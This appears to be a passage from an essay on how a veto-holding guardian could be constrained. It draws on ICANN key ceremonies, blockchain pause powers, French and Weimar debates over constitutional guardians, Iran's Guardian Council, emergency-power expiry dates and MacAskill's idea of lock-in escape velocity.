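ICANN keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices at two guarded sites, in Virginia and California. Each site has seven volunteers from different parts of the world, and at least three must take part to activate a device. The volunteers hold physical keys that open deposit boxes containing the necessary smart cards. Another seven volunteers hold shares that could restore a backup if five of them cooperated. Staff with separate roles open the safes, follow a published script and broadcast the ceremony, which takes place about four times a year.

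Paralysis has been a more visible problem than capture. In February 2020 ICANN had to postpone a ceremony because a safe would not open, and a locksmith drilled into it. Two months later, when the pandemic stopped volunteers from travelling, several sent their box keys to the site in tamper-evident bags and watched by video while staff used them. The staff prepared nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, in case travel was still impossible later in the year.

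The pandemic kept most of the volunteers away at once, which would be almost impossible under the simple calculation. ICANN kept the directory working by temporarily giving its own staff the means the volunteers were supposed to control. This was reasonable for a routine task that thousands of specialists could check afterwards. A guardian that did the same before a disputed veto would concentrate its power just when people most needed it divided. It should therefore appoint substitutes in advance.

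### Powers to pause

Blockchains offer closer parallels to a power that can only block. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and it can run programs that hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. Mistakes in these programs can cost millions within minutes, so many projects let a small group intervene.

Some of these groups have far more power than a guardian should. Arbitrum, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, has an elected Security Council of 12 members. Any nine of them, acting together, can change the network's software immediately in an emergency. Arbitrum's constitution allows no more than three members from one organisation, one fewer than the four needed to block a decision. This rule only limits open affiliations, so members from different organisations could still secretly agree to act together.

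ZKsync, another network, requires more signatures for a longer freeze. Under its 2024 design, three of the 12 council members can freeze the network for 12 hours, and nine can freeze it for seven days. This resembles the two-stage rule in the earlier table, because a few people can give a larger group time to decide.

#### Pause guardians

The lending system Compound has a "pause guardian" that can stop new deposits, new loans, transfers and the forced sale of borrowers' collateral. Only a vote by holders of Compound's tokens can restart them. A captured guardian could cause inconvenience and some losses, but it could not move anyone's money or prevent customers from repaying loans or withdrawing their savings.

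In September 2021 a faulty update made Compound pay out far too many reward tokens, putting about $80 million at risk. The guardian could not stop the payments. To keep it weak, Compound's designers had given it a closed list of powers, which did not include stopping rewards. Any correction had to go through a voting procedure that took about seven days, and in the meantime somebody triggered a function that exposed another $68 million or so.

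A halt can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. In November 2023 the guardian group for Aave, a larger lending system, paused one of its markets after a researcher reported a flaw. Nobody lost money to the flaw, but customers could not withdraw from the paused market or repay loans there until it reopened. Compound's exemption for withdrawals and repayments avoids this harm. An equivalent rule for a reflection period would let the guardian stop a project from advancing, but never stop people from abandoning or reversing it.

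In the most disputed case, a power to block transactions became a power to move money. In May 2025 thieves stole about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The operators who process Sui's transactions agreed to ignore transactions from the thieves' accounts, which froze about $160 million. A week later, operators with about 90 per cent of the voting power approved a software change that moved the frozen money without the thieves' signatures, to return it to its owners. Supporters said this returned stolen property. Critics replied that a small group had shown it could seize anybody's assets. Both descriptions are accurate, and a popular cause was enough for the operators to move this quickly from blocking transactions to making them.

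#### One-use pauses

Lido, a service that manages deposits of Ethereum's currency, uses a program called a GateSeal to limit such powers more tightly. A committee can use it to pause particular functions, including withdrawals, for a preset number of days. It works only once and, if unused, expires on a set date at most a year after its creation. Only Lido's token holders can install a new one or extend a pause.

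The committee can pause the system only once, so a pause made as a threat or for a minor reason would leave it with nothing for a real emergency. An attacker might exploit this by provoking a false alarm first. The power also expires on a set date unless token holders act, and in 2024 they installed a replacement for a GateSeal that was about to expire. Learning whether such dates end powers outside computer systems would require studying the history of emergency laws.

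These examples show that engineers can build a power that can halt a system but cannot restart it, take anything from it or halt it again, and that these limits can hold for years. They reveal less about how a guardian would behave under serious political pressure, because most of the disputes concerned theft and faulty software, which nearly everybody agreed should stop.

### Acts that need no key

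A blockchain can enforce its limits because its computers reject any transaction without the right signatures. A rocket engine can fire without a signature, so a shared key could control a launch only if the rocket, which the company itself builds, contained a lock that the company could not remove.

American nuclear weapons have had coded locks since the 1960s, so a soldier who steals one cannot easily set it off. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests research on controls built into the chips that run AI systems. But a government that designs a weapon can leave out the lock, and a country with its own chip factories can make chips without the controls. Locks work best against people who have to use somebody else's equipment, so a guardian could get some control over small groups that buy their rockets, computers or laboratory machines from a few suppliers, but very little over a state that makes its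 own.

For everything else, people have to carry out the veto. They might close a launch site, cut off its electricity, seize the fuel or arrest the engineers. The minimal guardian has no power to do any of these things, so it would have to ask governments to do them. Governments may refuse, as Russia and China have done with the sanctions on Iran, or use force on their own terms, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed the sites that inspectors were supposed to visit. Even a veto signed by nine of 12 key holders would not stop the probes from launching if the country that owns the launch site ignored it.

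## Who has the last word on what the mandate means

A government that ignored a veto would probably claim that the guardian had no right to issue it. It might argue that the probes can be recalled, so the launch is not irreversible and falls outside the mandate. Whoever settles that dispute has the last word on what the mandate means.

A guardian that has the final say on what its mandate means decides how much power it has, because it can widen the meaning of "irreversible" without changing the text. If a court has the final say instead, the guardian can block only what the court allows, and the court becomes the real guardian. Assigning detection, judgment and enforcement to separate bodies doesn't remove the problem, because each body must still interpret the same mandate.

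### Sieyès's jury and Napoleon's Senate

The French constitution of 1791 forbade the legislature to pass laws that infringed the rights it guaranteed, but named nobody to enforce the ban. Jaume (2002), in *Sieyes et le sens du jury constitutionnaire*, quotes a complaint from that year by the politician Clermont-Tonnerre. He wrote that comparing a law with a principle is useful only if a judge can rule on whether they conflict, and that no such judge existed.

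Emmanuel Sieyès, one of the French Revolution's leading theorists, proposed a "constitutional jury" in July 1795, after the Terror had shown what an unchecked assembly could do. Its 108 members, drawn from the legislature, would hear complaints that the legislature's decrees violated the constitution. His best argument was that a constitution is either a body of binding laws or nothing, and that binding laws need somebody to receive complaints when others break them.

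Sieyès presented a revised plan about two weeks later. As Jaume reads it, the jury would now check whether the two chambers had followed the correct procedure, not whether a law's content was constitutional. But Sieyès also gave the jury power to decide cases by natural fairness and to propose amendments to the constitution. A body meant to block violations had quickly acquired other powers while it was still only a proposal.

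Brown (2024), in *Sieyès's Constitutional Jury, the Pennsylvania Council of Censors, and the Debate*, sees the jury as an openly political guardian, despite its resemblance to an early constitutional court. In Brown's view, it was influenced by the Council of Censors, which Pennsylvania created in 1776. Voters were to elect the Council every seven years to report on whether officials had respected the constitution. It met only once, in 1783–84, and split along party lines.

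The French deputies rejected Sieyès's plan. One of them, Antoine Thibaudeau, objected that a guardian set over the public powers would become their master.

Sieyès got another chance in 1799, when he helped Napoleon Bonaparte seize power. According to the introduction to *Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès* (2014), a collection of his writings, he saw Napoleon as the guardian of the Revolution and underestimated his will to power. The new constitution created a *Sénat conservateur* ("conservative Senate") that could annul unconstitutional acts. Its members served for life, drew large salaries and could hold no other public office. Sieyès was its first president.

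The Senate soon found other uses for its authority:

- In December 1800 a bomb nearly killed Napoleon, who blamed the radical Jacobins and ordered the deportation of about 130 of them without trial. The Senate reasoned that the constitution was silent on such emergencies and that the Senate, as its interpreter and guardian, was the natural judge of them. It declared that the deportation preserved the constitution. The police soon established that royalists had planted the bomb.
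- In 1802 a fifth of the members of the two legislative chambers had to leave, and the constitution did not say how to choose them. The Senate could have drawn lots. It named the members who would stay instead, which removed critics of Napoleon such as Benjamin Constant.
- In August 1802 the Senate rewrote much of the constitution. It gave itself power to explain disputed articles and to settle whatever the text had not foreseen, but only on the government's initiative. Napoleon could now appoint extra senators, and senators could become ministers.
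- In May 1804 it made him emperor.

The Senate didn't turn against Napoleon until April 1814, when enemy armies were in Paris. It then deposed him for violating the constitution, although it had approved some of the violations.

Life terms and high pay did not keep the senators independent, because Napoleon could still offer them more. From 1803 he gave some of them estates with a house and an income for life. The Senate also could not annul an act unless the government or the Tribunate, a legislative chamber, referred it. Napoleon halved the Tribunate and then abolished it in 1807, which left nobody outside the government to bring a complaint. Whoever interprets a guardian's mandate would need to hear complaints from people the guardian cannot appoint or silence.

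### Schmitt and Kelsen

Jurists had the same argument in the last years of the Weimar Republic, the German democracy that Hitler destroyed. Carl Schmitt argued in a 1931 book that the president should guard the constitution. Hans Kelsen, who had helped design Austria's constitutional court and served on it, replied the same year that a court should do it.

Schmitt's best argument, as *Dispute over the Guardian of the Constitution* (Górnisiewicz, 2021) presents it, is that a court legislates when it settles the meaning of an unclear constitutional clause. A judge in an ordinary criminal case compares the facts with a rule that already exists. But constitutions are often compromises between hostile parties, who use vague wording to leave their disagreements unresolved, and a court that decides what this wording means is creating the rule it claims to apply. Schmitt added that courts respond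 too late in an emergency, while a president is always on duty and has been elected by the whole people.

Kelsen replied that nobody should judge their own case. The president and the government are among those most likely to violate a constitution, so they are badly placed to rule on violations. He accepted that judges make law when they resolve doubts, but thought they do so in every field, and that legislating differs from judging only in degree. If courts had to stop wherever a rule became unclear, they could do little except establish facts. He also doubted that an elected president would be neutral, since he needs a party to win office.

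Kelsen warned, though, that a constitution full of vague words such as "justice" would transfer power from parliament to the court. He suggested letting parliament elect some of the judges in proportion to the parties' strength, so that political influence would at least be visible.

A case soon tested both positions. On 20 July 1932 Germany's chancellor, Franz von Papen, used an emergency decree from President Hindenburg to remove the government of Prussia, the largest German state. Prussia appealed to a special court for disputes between the states and the national government. According to *The Guardian of the Constitution*, Vinx's translation of the debate, the court ruled in October that von Papen could not permanently depose the Prussian ministers but could temporarily keep control of Prussia's administration. Three months later Hitler became chancellor, and his colleague Hermann Göring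 took over as commissioner for Prussia.

Schmitt had represented the national government in court. Kelsen thought the judges had been too deferential to the president, who had issued the decree under review and was responsible for carrying out the court's judgments. He believed a proper constitutional court would have done better. It might have, but it would still have needed somebody to return the ministers to their offices. Schmitt's choice of guardian, President Hindenburg, did worse, since he appointed Hitler.

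In The New Rambler's *Guarding the Guardians*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer says that Kelsen assumed too easily that people would obey a constitutional court. When Arkansas resisted the US Supreme Court's ruling against racial segregation in schools, President Eisenhower had to send troops to Little Rock to enforce it.

Schmitt was right that whoever decides what "irreversible" means is making policy, but that is a reason not to let the guardian decide, because it would be making policy about its own power. His point about speed also matters, because a court that takes a year to interpret the mandate is useless if the launch is tomorrow. The mandate could let a veto take effect immediately but lapse after, say, 60 days unless the interpreter upholds it.

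### How "supervision" became selection in Iran

Iran's Guardian Council interprets its own mandate. It can reject any law that it finds contrary to Islam or the constitution, and it is also the constitution's official interpreter. The Supreme Leader appoints six of its 12 members, who are clerics. Parliament elects the other six, who are lawyers, from a list drawn up by the head of the judiciary, whom the Leader also appoints.

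Article 99 of the constitution makes the Council responsible for "supervising" elections. In 1991 the head of its own election board, who was also a member of the Council, asked the Council what this meant. It answered that supervision covered every stage of an election, including approving and rejecting candidates. In the 1992 parliamentary election the Council rejected about a third of the candidates, including some 40 sitting members. In 2004 it rejected more than 2,000 people, about 80 of them sitting members.

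The Council's reading had some logic, since supervision means little if the supervisor can do nothing about an unqualified candidate. But another article expressly requires the Council to approve candidates for president. The drafters therefore knew how to grant that power, and they did not grant it for parliamentary candidates.

The constitution requires three-quarters of the Council's members to agree on an interpretation. This was a weak safeguard because all 12 members belonged to the body that would gain. In 2003, reformers in parliament passed a bill to restrict the vetting of candidates, and the Council vetoed it.

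The Guardian Council and parliament disagreed so often in the 1980s that Ruhollah Khomeini, then the Leader, created the Expediency Council in 1988 to decide between them. The Expediency Council became another interpreter of the mandate, and the Leader appoints its members as well.

A guardian with a duty to "protect" the reflection period could expand its powers in the same way. It might conclude that protection requires the power to approve the leaders of space companies, or the candidates for the legislature that can amend its mandate. The mandate should therefore list the guardian's powers and state that its duties give it no others.

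### Two courts and the European Central Bank

Two courts each claim the last word on the limits of the European Union's powers. The EU has only the powers that its member states have given it by treaty. Its Court of Justice says that only it can rule on whether an EU institution has exceeded those powers, because EU law would otherwise mean different things in different countries. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepts this in general but reserves the right to object in extreme cases. It argues that if EU bodies alone decided their own limits, they could expand their powers without changing the treaties.

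The conflict came to a head over the Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP), through which the European Central Bank bought more than €2 trillion of mostly government bonds. German citizens complained that the bank was making economic policy, which the treaties leave largely to the member states. The German court sought a ruling from the Court of Justice, which upheld the programme in December 2018.

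On 5 May 2020 the German judges voted seven to one not to follow that ruling. They called its reasoning incomprehensible and held that both the Court of Justice and the European Central Bank had exceeded their powers. Germany's central bank would have to leave the programme within three months unless the European Central Bank showed that it had properly weighed the programme's economic side effects. Three days later the Court of Justice said that only it could rule that an EU institution's act breaches EU law.

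Neither court withdrew its claim, but other institutions worked around the dispute. The European Central Bank supplied documents explaining its reasoning, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued. In 2021 the German court rejected a request to enforce its judgment further. The European Commission began legal proceedings against Germany but dropped them after the German government promised to do what it could to prevent a repetition. The government cannot tell the constitutional court how to rule, so its promise did not settle which court has the last word.

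This is good evidence that a legal system can work for years without an agreed final interpreter. Each court had reason to avoid forcing a decision on which of them had the final say, and the bank had to explain itself better than it otherwise would have. But the bank could buy bonds while the courts argued and sell them later if it lost. The company could not undo a launch of self-copying probes, so it would get its way whatever the courts eventually decided.

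### An umpire for vetoes

*Vetoes, deadlock and deliberative umpiring* (Levy and O'Flynn, 2024) proposes an independent umpire for countries where ethnic or religious communities can veto legislation. Its main example is Northern Ireland. If 30 members of the Assembly sign a "petition of concern" about a measure, it passes only with enough support from both nationalists and unionists. The procedure was meant to protect communities' vital interests, but members used it 159 times, including against same-sex marriage and planning reform.

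The umpire would apply a proportionality test, which courts already use in disputes about rights and federal powers. The test has four steps, illustrated here with a veto of a probe launch.

1. Is the objective legitimate? Preventing an irreversible loss would be, but disliking the settlement of space would not.
2. Does the veto serve that objective? It might not if another country was about to launch identical probes.
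3. Is there a less restrictive way to achieve it? Blocking the probes' ability to copy themselves might be enough, without blocking the whole mission.
4. Is the benefit in proportion to the burden? The umpire would weigh the loss avoided against the cost of delay.

Levy and O'Flynn would require both sides to justify themselves, because the measure may be as objectionable as the veto. They expect the umpire's published reasons to show people which vetoes will survive. They prefer case-by-case judgment to a closed list of vital interests because these interests change over time.

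The first two steps would suit a guardian. The third is useful if the umpire only strikes down vetoes that are too broad and does not let the guardian dictate a replacement. The fourth requires weighing benefits against burdens, so the umpire would have to decide whether settling the stars is a good idea, a power that the minimal design withholds from the guardian. Requiring the company to prove a legitimate objective would have a similar effect. A guardian's umpire should therefore put the burden of proof on the guardian alone and stop after the third step.

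Courts applying the test can also reach opposite conclusions. The PSPP dispute was largely about proportionality, and two experienced courts disagreed about whether the European Central Bank had satisfied it.

No country has tried this kind of umpire, but in 2020 Northern Ireland's parties agreed to restrict one form of veto, the petition of concern, by requiring reasons for each petition and allowing 14 days for discussion. They filed none in the next two years. In February 2022, however, the Democratic Unionist Party brought down the government by withdrawing its first minister, another form of veto, which the parties had left without any review.

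Bosnia shows how an official with the power to interpret a mandate can gain powers beyond interpretation. The 1995 peace agreement made an international official, the High Representative, the final authority on interpreting its civilian provisions. In 1997 the governments overseeing the peace endorsed a reading of this role that included making binding decisions. High Representatives have since imposed laws and dismissed more than a hundred officials. They broke many deadlocks, but Levy and O’Flynn cite a concern that an arbiter with such powers can encourage politicians to wait for an imposed solution instead of compromising.

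### An AI that remembers what the founders meant

An AI system might seem to avoid the self-interest of judges and officials. In the AI-enforced constitution that MacAskill describes for Forethought, the AI would also settle disputes about what the text means. He compares checking the AI against its original version to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. He offers the idea as an example of how values could last indefinitely, not as a recommendation.

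The comparison also shows a weakness in the idea. In 1791 Madison told Congress that the Constitution did not allow it to create a national bank, while Hamilton argued that it did. As president in 1816, Madison signed the charter of a second national bank, because by then he thought long practice had settled the matter. Anyone who consulted the ghosts would have to choose between Madison and Hamilton, and also between Madison's earlier and later views.

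An AI trained on the founding text would face the same gaps as a human reader. If the drafters never considered whether it is acceptable to reverse the creation of digital minds by switching them off, there may be no fact about what they meant. The AI would still produce an answer, and this new political decision would look like a report of an old one. Schmitt's objection to courts therefore applies here with more force.

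Perfect fidelity also preserves the founders' mistakes. The US Constitution of 1787 protected the slave trade for 20 years and required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery. An interpreter that followed the founders' intentions exactly would have kept enforcing the second rule until somebody amended the text. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend partly on new people replacing old ones, a process that an interpreter that never died would interrupt. That interruption would be especially harmful during a reflection period, when people are supposed to be finding their mistakes.

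A duty to stay open to correction would not solve this problem, since Goertzel admits that his AI Nanny could misread that duty too. Reloading the original version would not help either. Comparing versions shows only whether the AI has changed, so if the original misunderstood "irreversible", the checks would not detect the mistake.

An AI could be more useful as an adviser. Several teams could train separate systems on the mandate and ask them all about each disputed case. If the systems agreed with each other but not with the guardian, the guardian would have to explain its reading publicly. If the systems disagreed, the text probably would not settle the question, and people would have to decide. This works only if the teams are independent, since systems with the same training may share a mistake. Goertzel recommends getting a sense of how his Nanny behaves before giving it much power.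 Similarly, an AI adviser could begin with invented cases and old court disputes.

### Capture and deadlock

Each possible final interpreter has a different weak point.

| Final interpreter | Who could capture it | What happens in a deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| The guardian itself | Whoever appoints its members, though they gain from a broad reading even without pressure | Its existing reading continues |
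| A separate court | Whoever appoints the judges or controls who may bring a case | A rule for tied votes decides, and empty seats can stop the court working |
| A legislature that can override by supermajority | A bloc just large enough to prevent the override | The guardian's reading stands |
| A randomly chosen jury | Whoever draws the names, picks the expert witnesses and words the question | A new jury starts again, or a default applies |
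| Several interpreters, none of them final | Anyone who controls one of them can start a dispute | Whoever controls the launch site decides in practice |
| An AI trained on the founding text | Its developers, and whoever keeps the original copy | None, since it always gives an answer |

A legislative override can be designed so that lawmakers could narrow the guardian's reading of the mandate but never widen it. In a chamber of 300 with a two-thirds rule, 200 votes could release a blocked project and 101 could keep the veto in place. The French politician Armand de Kersaint suggested a different safeguard in 1793. His tribunal of censors could object to the form of a law, but according to Jaume the legislature would prevail if the disagreement persisted through two legislatures. Voters would have a say between the two legislatures, but two terms would be a long wait for a project that ought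 to go ahead.

Levy and O'Flynn prefer a commission or a randomly chosen group of citizens to a court, partly because a court that loses its reputation for neutrality by ruling on vetoes loses it in its other cases too. Random selection makes the group hard to capture in advance, since nobody knows whom to bribe. The group has to be fairly large to keep a minority view from gaining a majority by chance. If 40 per cent of the public favours a broad reading of the mandate, people with that view will be a majority in about 16 per cent of 12-person groups but only about 2 per cent of 101-person groups.

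Juries are less good at ruling consistently. If 55 per cent of the public would uphold a particular veto, two juries of 101 people who voted according to their initial opinions would reach opposite verdicts about a quarter of the time. A company could keep resubmitting the same launch until a jury approved it, so the mandate would have to make earlier verdicts binding for some years, or use juries only for rare disputes about the limits of the guardian's power.

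### Must the regress end in one body?

If every authority needs another to control it, the chain seems either to go on forever or to end in an authority that nobody controls. Thomas Hobbes used this argument in *Leviathan* (1651). He wrote that placing a judge above the sovereign creates a new sovereign, who would need a third to punish him, and so on without end. He concluded that the highest power cannot be bound by its own laws.

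Even if every dispute has to end with some body's decision, it doesn't follow that one body has to decide every dispute. A court can have the last word on whether a launch falls within the mandate, a legislature on the wording of the mandate, and voters on who sits in the legislature. Each is bound by the others' decisions on the questions it doesn't settle itself, so no single body has final authority over the rest.

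Some circles of accountability give no protection. In Iran, an elected body of clerics called the Assembly of Experts chooses the Supreme Leader and can dismiss him. The Guardian Council decides who may stand for the Assembly, and the Leader controls appointments to the Council. Each is formally accountable to another, but each also helps to select people who will agree with the next. Napoleon and his Senate formed a smaller circle of the same kind, in which the senators gave him power and received money from him.

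Each body in a guardian's circle should therefore be able to stop the next one from exceeding its role, but have no power to choose that body's members. The court that reviews the guardian's vetoes should have no part in selecting the legislators who can amend the mandate, and neither the guardian nor the legislators who appoint it should select the judges.

The bodies could still disagree about which of them should decide a dispute, as the German and European courts did. A jury drawn by lot could settle that one disagreement and then disband. It would have the last word, but it couldn't expand its authority over time or choose its next case. This is probably as close as a written mandate can come to having no permanent final interpreter, though someone would still have to run the lottery honestly.

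Even a well-designed circle depends on officials, engineers and soldiers outside it to carry out its decisions. They would be more likely to obey a body whose decisions others had accepted for years, and a new guardian would have no such record when it issued its first veto.

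## Expiry dates: the record of temporary powers

A sunset clause limits a guardian even if the courts read the guardian's mandate too broadly. Governments have put expiry dates on strong powers since the Roman Republic. How well these dates worked has depended largely on who controlled renewal.

### Dictators and decemvirs

In a crisis, a Roman consul could appoint a dictator to carry out a particular task. The dictator outranked every other official until he finished the task, for a maximum of six months. Cincinnatus, the most famous dictator, supposedly defeated an invading army in 458 BC and resigned on the sixteenth day. Rome appointed dozens of dictators over the next two and a half centuries, and there is no reliable account of one who refused to leave. Later Roman lists include four years in which dictators replaced the consuls, but most historians think those years are fictitious.

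A dictator could not lawfully extend his own term. The consuls and the Senate stayed in place while he served, and his soldiers were citizens who expected to go home.

The decemvirs, a board of ten men, faced no such check. According to Livy, Rome suspended the consuls and tribunes in 451 BC so that the board could write down the laws. Appius Claudius, its leading member, presided over the election of a second board and arranged his own re-election. When its year ended, the second board stayed in office without calling elections, and no other official could call them. It resigned only after the army and the plebeians walked out. Historians doubt much of this story, but it illustrates a real weakness in a time limit that depends on the office-holder to organise the succession.

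The six-month limit disappeared once generals had armies loyal to them personally. Sulla became dictator in 82 BC with no end date, though he resigned within about three years. Julius Caesar held the dictatorship for 11 days in 49 BC and then for a year, before receiving it for ten years and, in early 44 BC, for life.

### American emergencies

In the early 1970s the US Senate set up a committee to study the effects of ending an emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950. The committee found three more still in force, including Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933, as the journalist Becky Little notes. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the old emergencies and put a one-year limit on new ones.

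The president, who holds the power, can also renew it for another year each time it nears that limit, by publishing a notice in the 90 days before the anniversary. One such notice, in a House record reproduced by congress.wiki (2026), extended the emergency that President Trump had declared in April 2025 as the basis for tariffs on most imports.

| Date | Emergencies declared under the Act | Still in effect |
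|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | | 28 |
| February 2019 | 58 | 31 |
| October 2019 | | 34 |
| May 2022 | 75 | More than 40 |

The 2017 count comes from Lawfare's *Emergencies Without End*, and the two from 2019 come from Snopes and the Federation of American Scientists. The 2022 figures come from the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, quoted in Reason's *Congress Warned About Abuses of Presidential Emergency Powers*. By July 2025 presidents had declared about 90 emergencies, and about 50 were still running. The Brennan Center, a law institute at New York University, had earlier calculated their average length as 9.6 years.

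As a second check, the original Act let Congress end an emergency by a simple majority in each chamber, without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress cannot use such legislative vetoes. Congress now needs a joint resolution to end an emergency. The president can veto that resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators out of 100. The Brennan Center reports that Congress voted to end one emergency, but the president vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued.

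The Act also requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) found no public record of such a meeting between 1980 and the first termination resolution in 2005–06. Members had introduced 16 such resolutions by early 2025, and only one had become law. It ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, a month before President Biden planned to end it.

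In 2025 the House leadership found a way to avoid holding votes. The Act gives a committee 15 calendar days to report a resolution. According to the National Taxpayers Union's *The House of Representatives Should Not Change Its Rules*, the House adopted a rule that no day between 9 April and 30 September would count as a "calendar day", so the 15 days could not run out. In February 2026 the House passed *H. J. Res. 72* (2026), which would end one of Trump's 2025 emergencies, but such a resolution must also pass the Senate and then either be signed by the president or get enough votes to override his veto.

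A long emergency isn't necessarily an abuse, since many are the legal basis for sanctions that Congress supports. Presidents have also let more than 40 emergencies lapse, but mostly when they no longer wanted the powers, so these cases don't show that an expiry date can end a power whose holder wants to keep it.

Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* quotes Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, on the sanctions framework that President Bush created after 9/11. She wrote that nobody decided to make it permanent: "Renewal simply continued, because letting the authority lapse was unthinkable." Officials later used it for purposes its drafters had not considered, such as combating fentanyl.

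### Surveillance laws

American surveillance powers are a useful comparison because only Congress, not the agencies that use them, can renew them. The Patriot Act of 2001 put an expiry date on 16 of its provisions. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It repeatedly extended the other two, along with a related power from 2004. All three lapsed on 15 March 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on a new version. Congress has not restored them, though investigators could still use them in cases that had begun before then.

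Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a much larger power. It lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. Agencies also pick up Americans' messages this way and can search them later. Congress enacted it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In April 2026 Congress extended it by ten days. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Congress then extended it by about six more weeks. The House rejected another extension on 11 June, and the law expired the next day.

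The surveillance continued under a special court's latest approval, dated 17 March 2026, a month before the law's original deadline. The court approves the programme for up to a year at a time, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay valid until their own expiry dates. Yahoo tested an earlier version of this rule in 2008 by refusing to comply after a law lapsed. The court ordered it to comply, and Congress then strengthened the rule, according to the Brennan Center.

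According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the Director of National Intelligence testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection, but he warned that companies might start refusing to cooperate. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the law was still lapsed in early December.

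A guardian could exploit the same gap between a power and the orders issued under it. If its mandate ended in June but its vetoes lasted 50 years, it could keep control of a hundred projects by vetoing them in May. The mandate should say that no veto outlasts the guardian that issued it.

Expiry dates also give legislators bargaining power. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) describes the deadline as an opportunity for Congress to play an active part in oversight. In April the House passed a renewal with monthly reviews of the FBI's searches for Americans' information and criminal penalties for knowing violations, but the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking it up. Supporters of the programme tried to limit this leverage by pushing for a vote before newly elected members arrived (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*,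 2026). One suggestion was to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, so that members could not reject one without the other.

Six days before the law expired, two senior senators also asked the administration to draft, "if necessary", an executive order that would fill the gap by authorising surveillance without Congress. A sunset clause does not prevent the holder of a power from claiming the same power on another legal basis.

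#### Sunset laws in the American states

Research on sunset clauses mostly concerns ordinary government agencies. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, which set dates for agencies to close unless the legislature renewed them, and 35 other states had followed by the early 1980s. Richard Kearney found in a 1990 survey that about a dozen of these states had repealed or suspended their laws. The reviews took a lot of time, and the agencies that closed were mostly small. Texas has used its law more actively, and its Sunset Commission counts more than 90 agencies and programmes abolished since 1977, although other bodies took over the work of about half.

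This evidence suggests that expiry dates can close minor bodies and prompt changes in larger ones. We can infer little from it about a guardian, because a board that licenses barbers has few ways to resist closure.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A temporary power can also become permanent if its holder uses each term to secure the next. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can very probably stay in power for ten years. They use those years to make another 20 very likely, then use the 20 to secure 40. They don't need a plan for permanent rule at the start. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the speed a rocket needs to leave a planet for good.

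Let r₁ be the risk that a ruler loses power at the first renewal, r₂ the risk at the second, and so on. The chance of surviving n renewals is

(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

If every renewal carries a 10 per cent risk, the chance of surviving 20 of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, and the ruler is certain to fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each time, the chance of surviving for ever is

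0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

As long as no single risk is 100 per cent, the chance of lasting for ever is above zero if the sum of the risks, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, is finite, and zero if the sum grows without limit. In the halving case the sum is 0.2.

| Risk at each renewal | Survives 20 renewals | Survives 1,000 | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 12% | Practically 0 | 0 |
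| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … (10% divided by the number of the renewal) | 69% | 47% | 0 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … (halving) | 81% | 81% | 81% |

In the middle row, the risk at each renewal keeps falling, but too slowly for the sum of the risks to stay finite. The ruler is therefore certain to fall eventually, but still has almost an even chance of surviving 1,000 renewals. Ord's calculation of existential security uses the same arithmetic, so either a civilisation or a tyranny can become safe if its risk falls fast enough for the sum to stay finite.

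Longer terms can keep a ruler in power far longer, even if the risk of losing power at each renewal stays at 10 per cent. Twenty ten-year terms last 200 years. If the first term is ten years and each later term is twice as long as the one before, 20 terms last 10 × (2²⁰ − 1) years, or more than ten million. The ruler still has a 12 per cent chance of surviving them all, so the certainty that the government will fall one day would not comfort the people living under it.

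Caesar's terms as dictator lengthened in much this way, from 11 days to life. But the risk did not fall as the terms grew longer, because each extension alarmed more senators, and some of them murdered him within weeks of the last extension. MacAskill's argument depends on new technology removing such dangers, for example AI soldiers that never rebel and surveillance that detects every plot.

Rulers who aren't greedy may also hold on to power. MacAskill argues that power helps people protect whatever they value, so giving it up might seem morally reckless to them. This applies especially to a guardian, whose members would presumably believe that humanity's future depended on their work. They might sincerely conclude that it was the wrong time to give up their power. Even with only a veto, they could block projects that would make the guardian unnecessary or strengthen its critics.

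### Short pauses that extend themselves

MacAskill thinks the same process could work in humanity's favour. He calls it bootstrapping to viatopia, his word for a society on track to reach a near-best outcome. If the country that leads in AI pauses its most advanced work for one month, the people in charge may see by the end that they need another month, and later several more. A short pause is much easier to agree to than one of several decades, and the leading country might manage it alone without losing its lead. Those who decide on each extension will also know more than anyone does today and have better AI advice.

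His other example is a global convention with one month to write a constitution for a world with AGI. The delegates could adopt a one-year constitution and renegotiate it when it expires. Deliberation would then take as long as necessary, which might be a few months or thousands of years.

One reader of the post objected that a series of ever-longer constitutions could equally describe a world sliding gradually into lock-in, first for a month and then for a year. The same reader noted that a ruler's aims stay fixed as the ruler's power grows, but deliberation is supposed to change people's aims, so it is less clear why one pause should lead to a longer one. Another reader worried that people who favour rapid progress would oppose a one-month pause because they would expect it to lead to an indefinite one.

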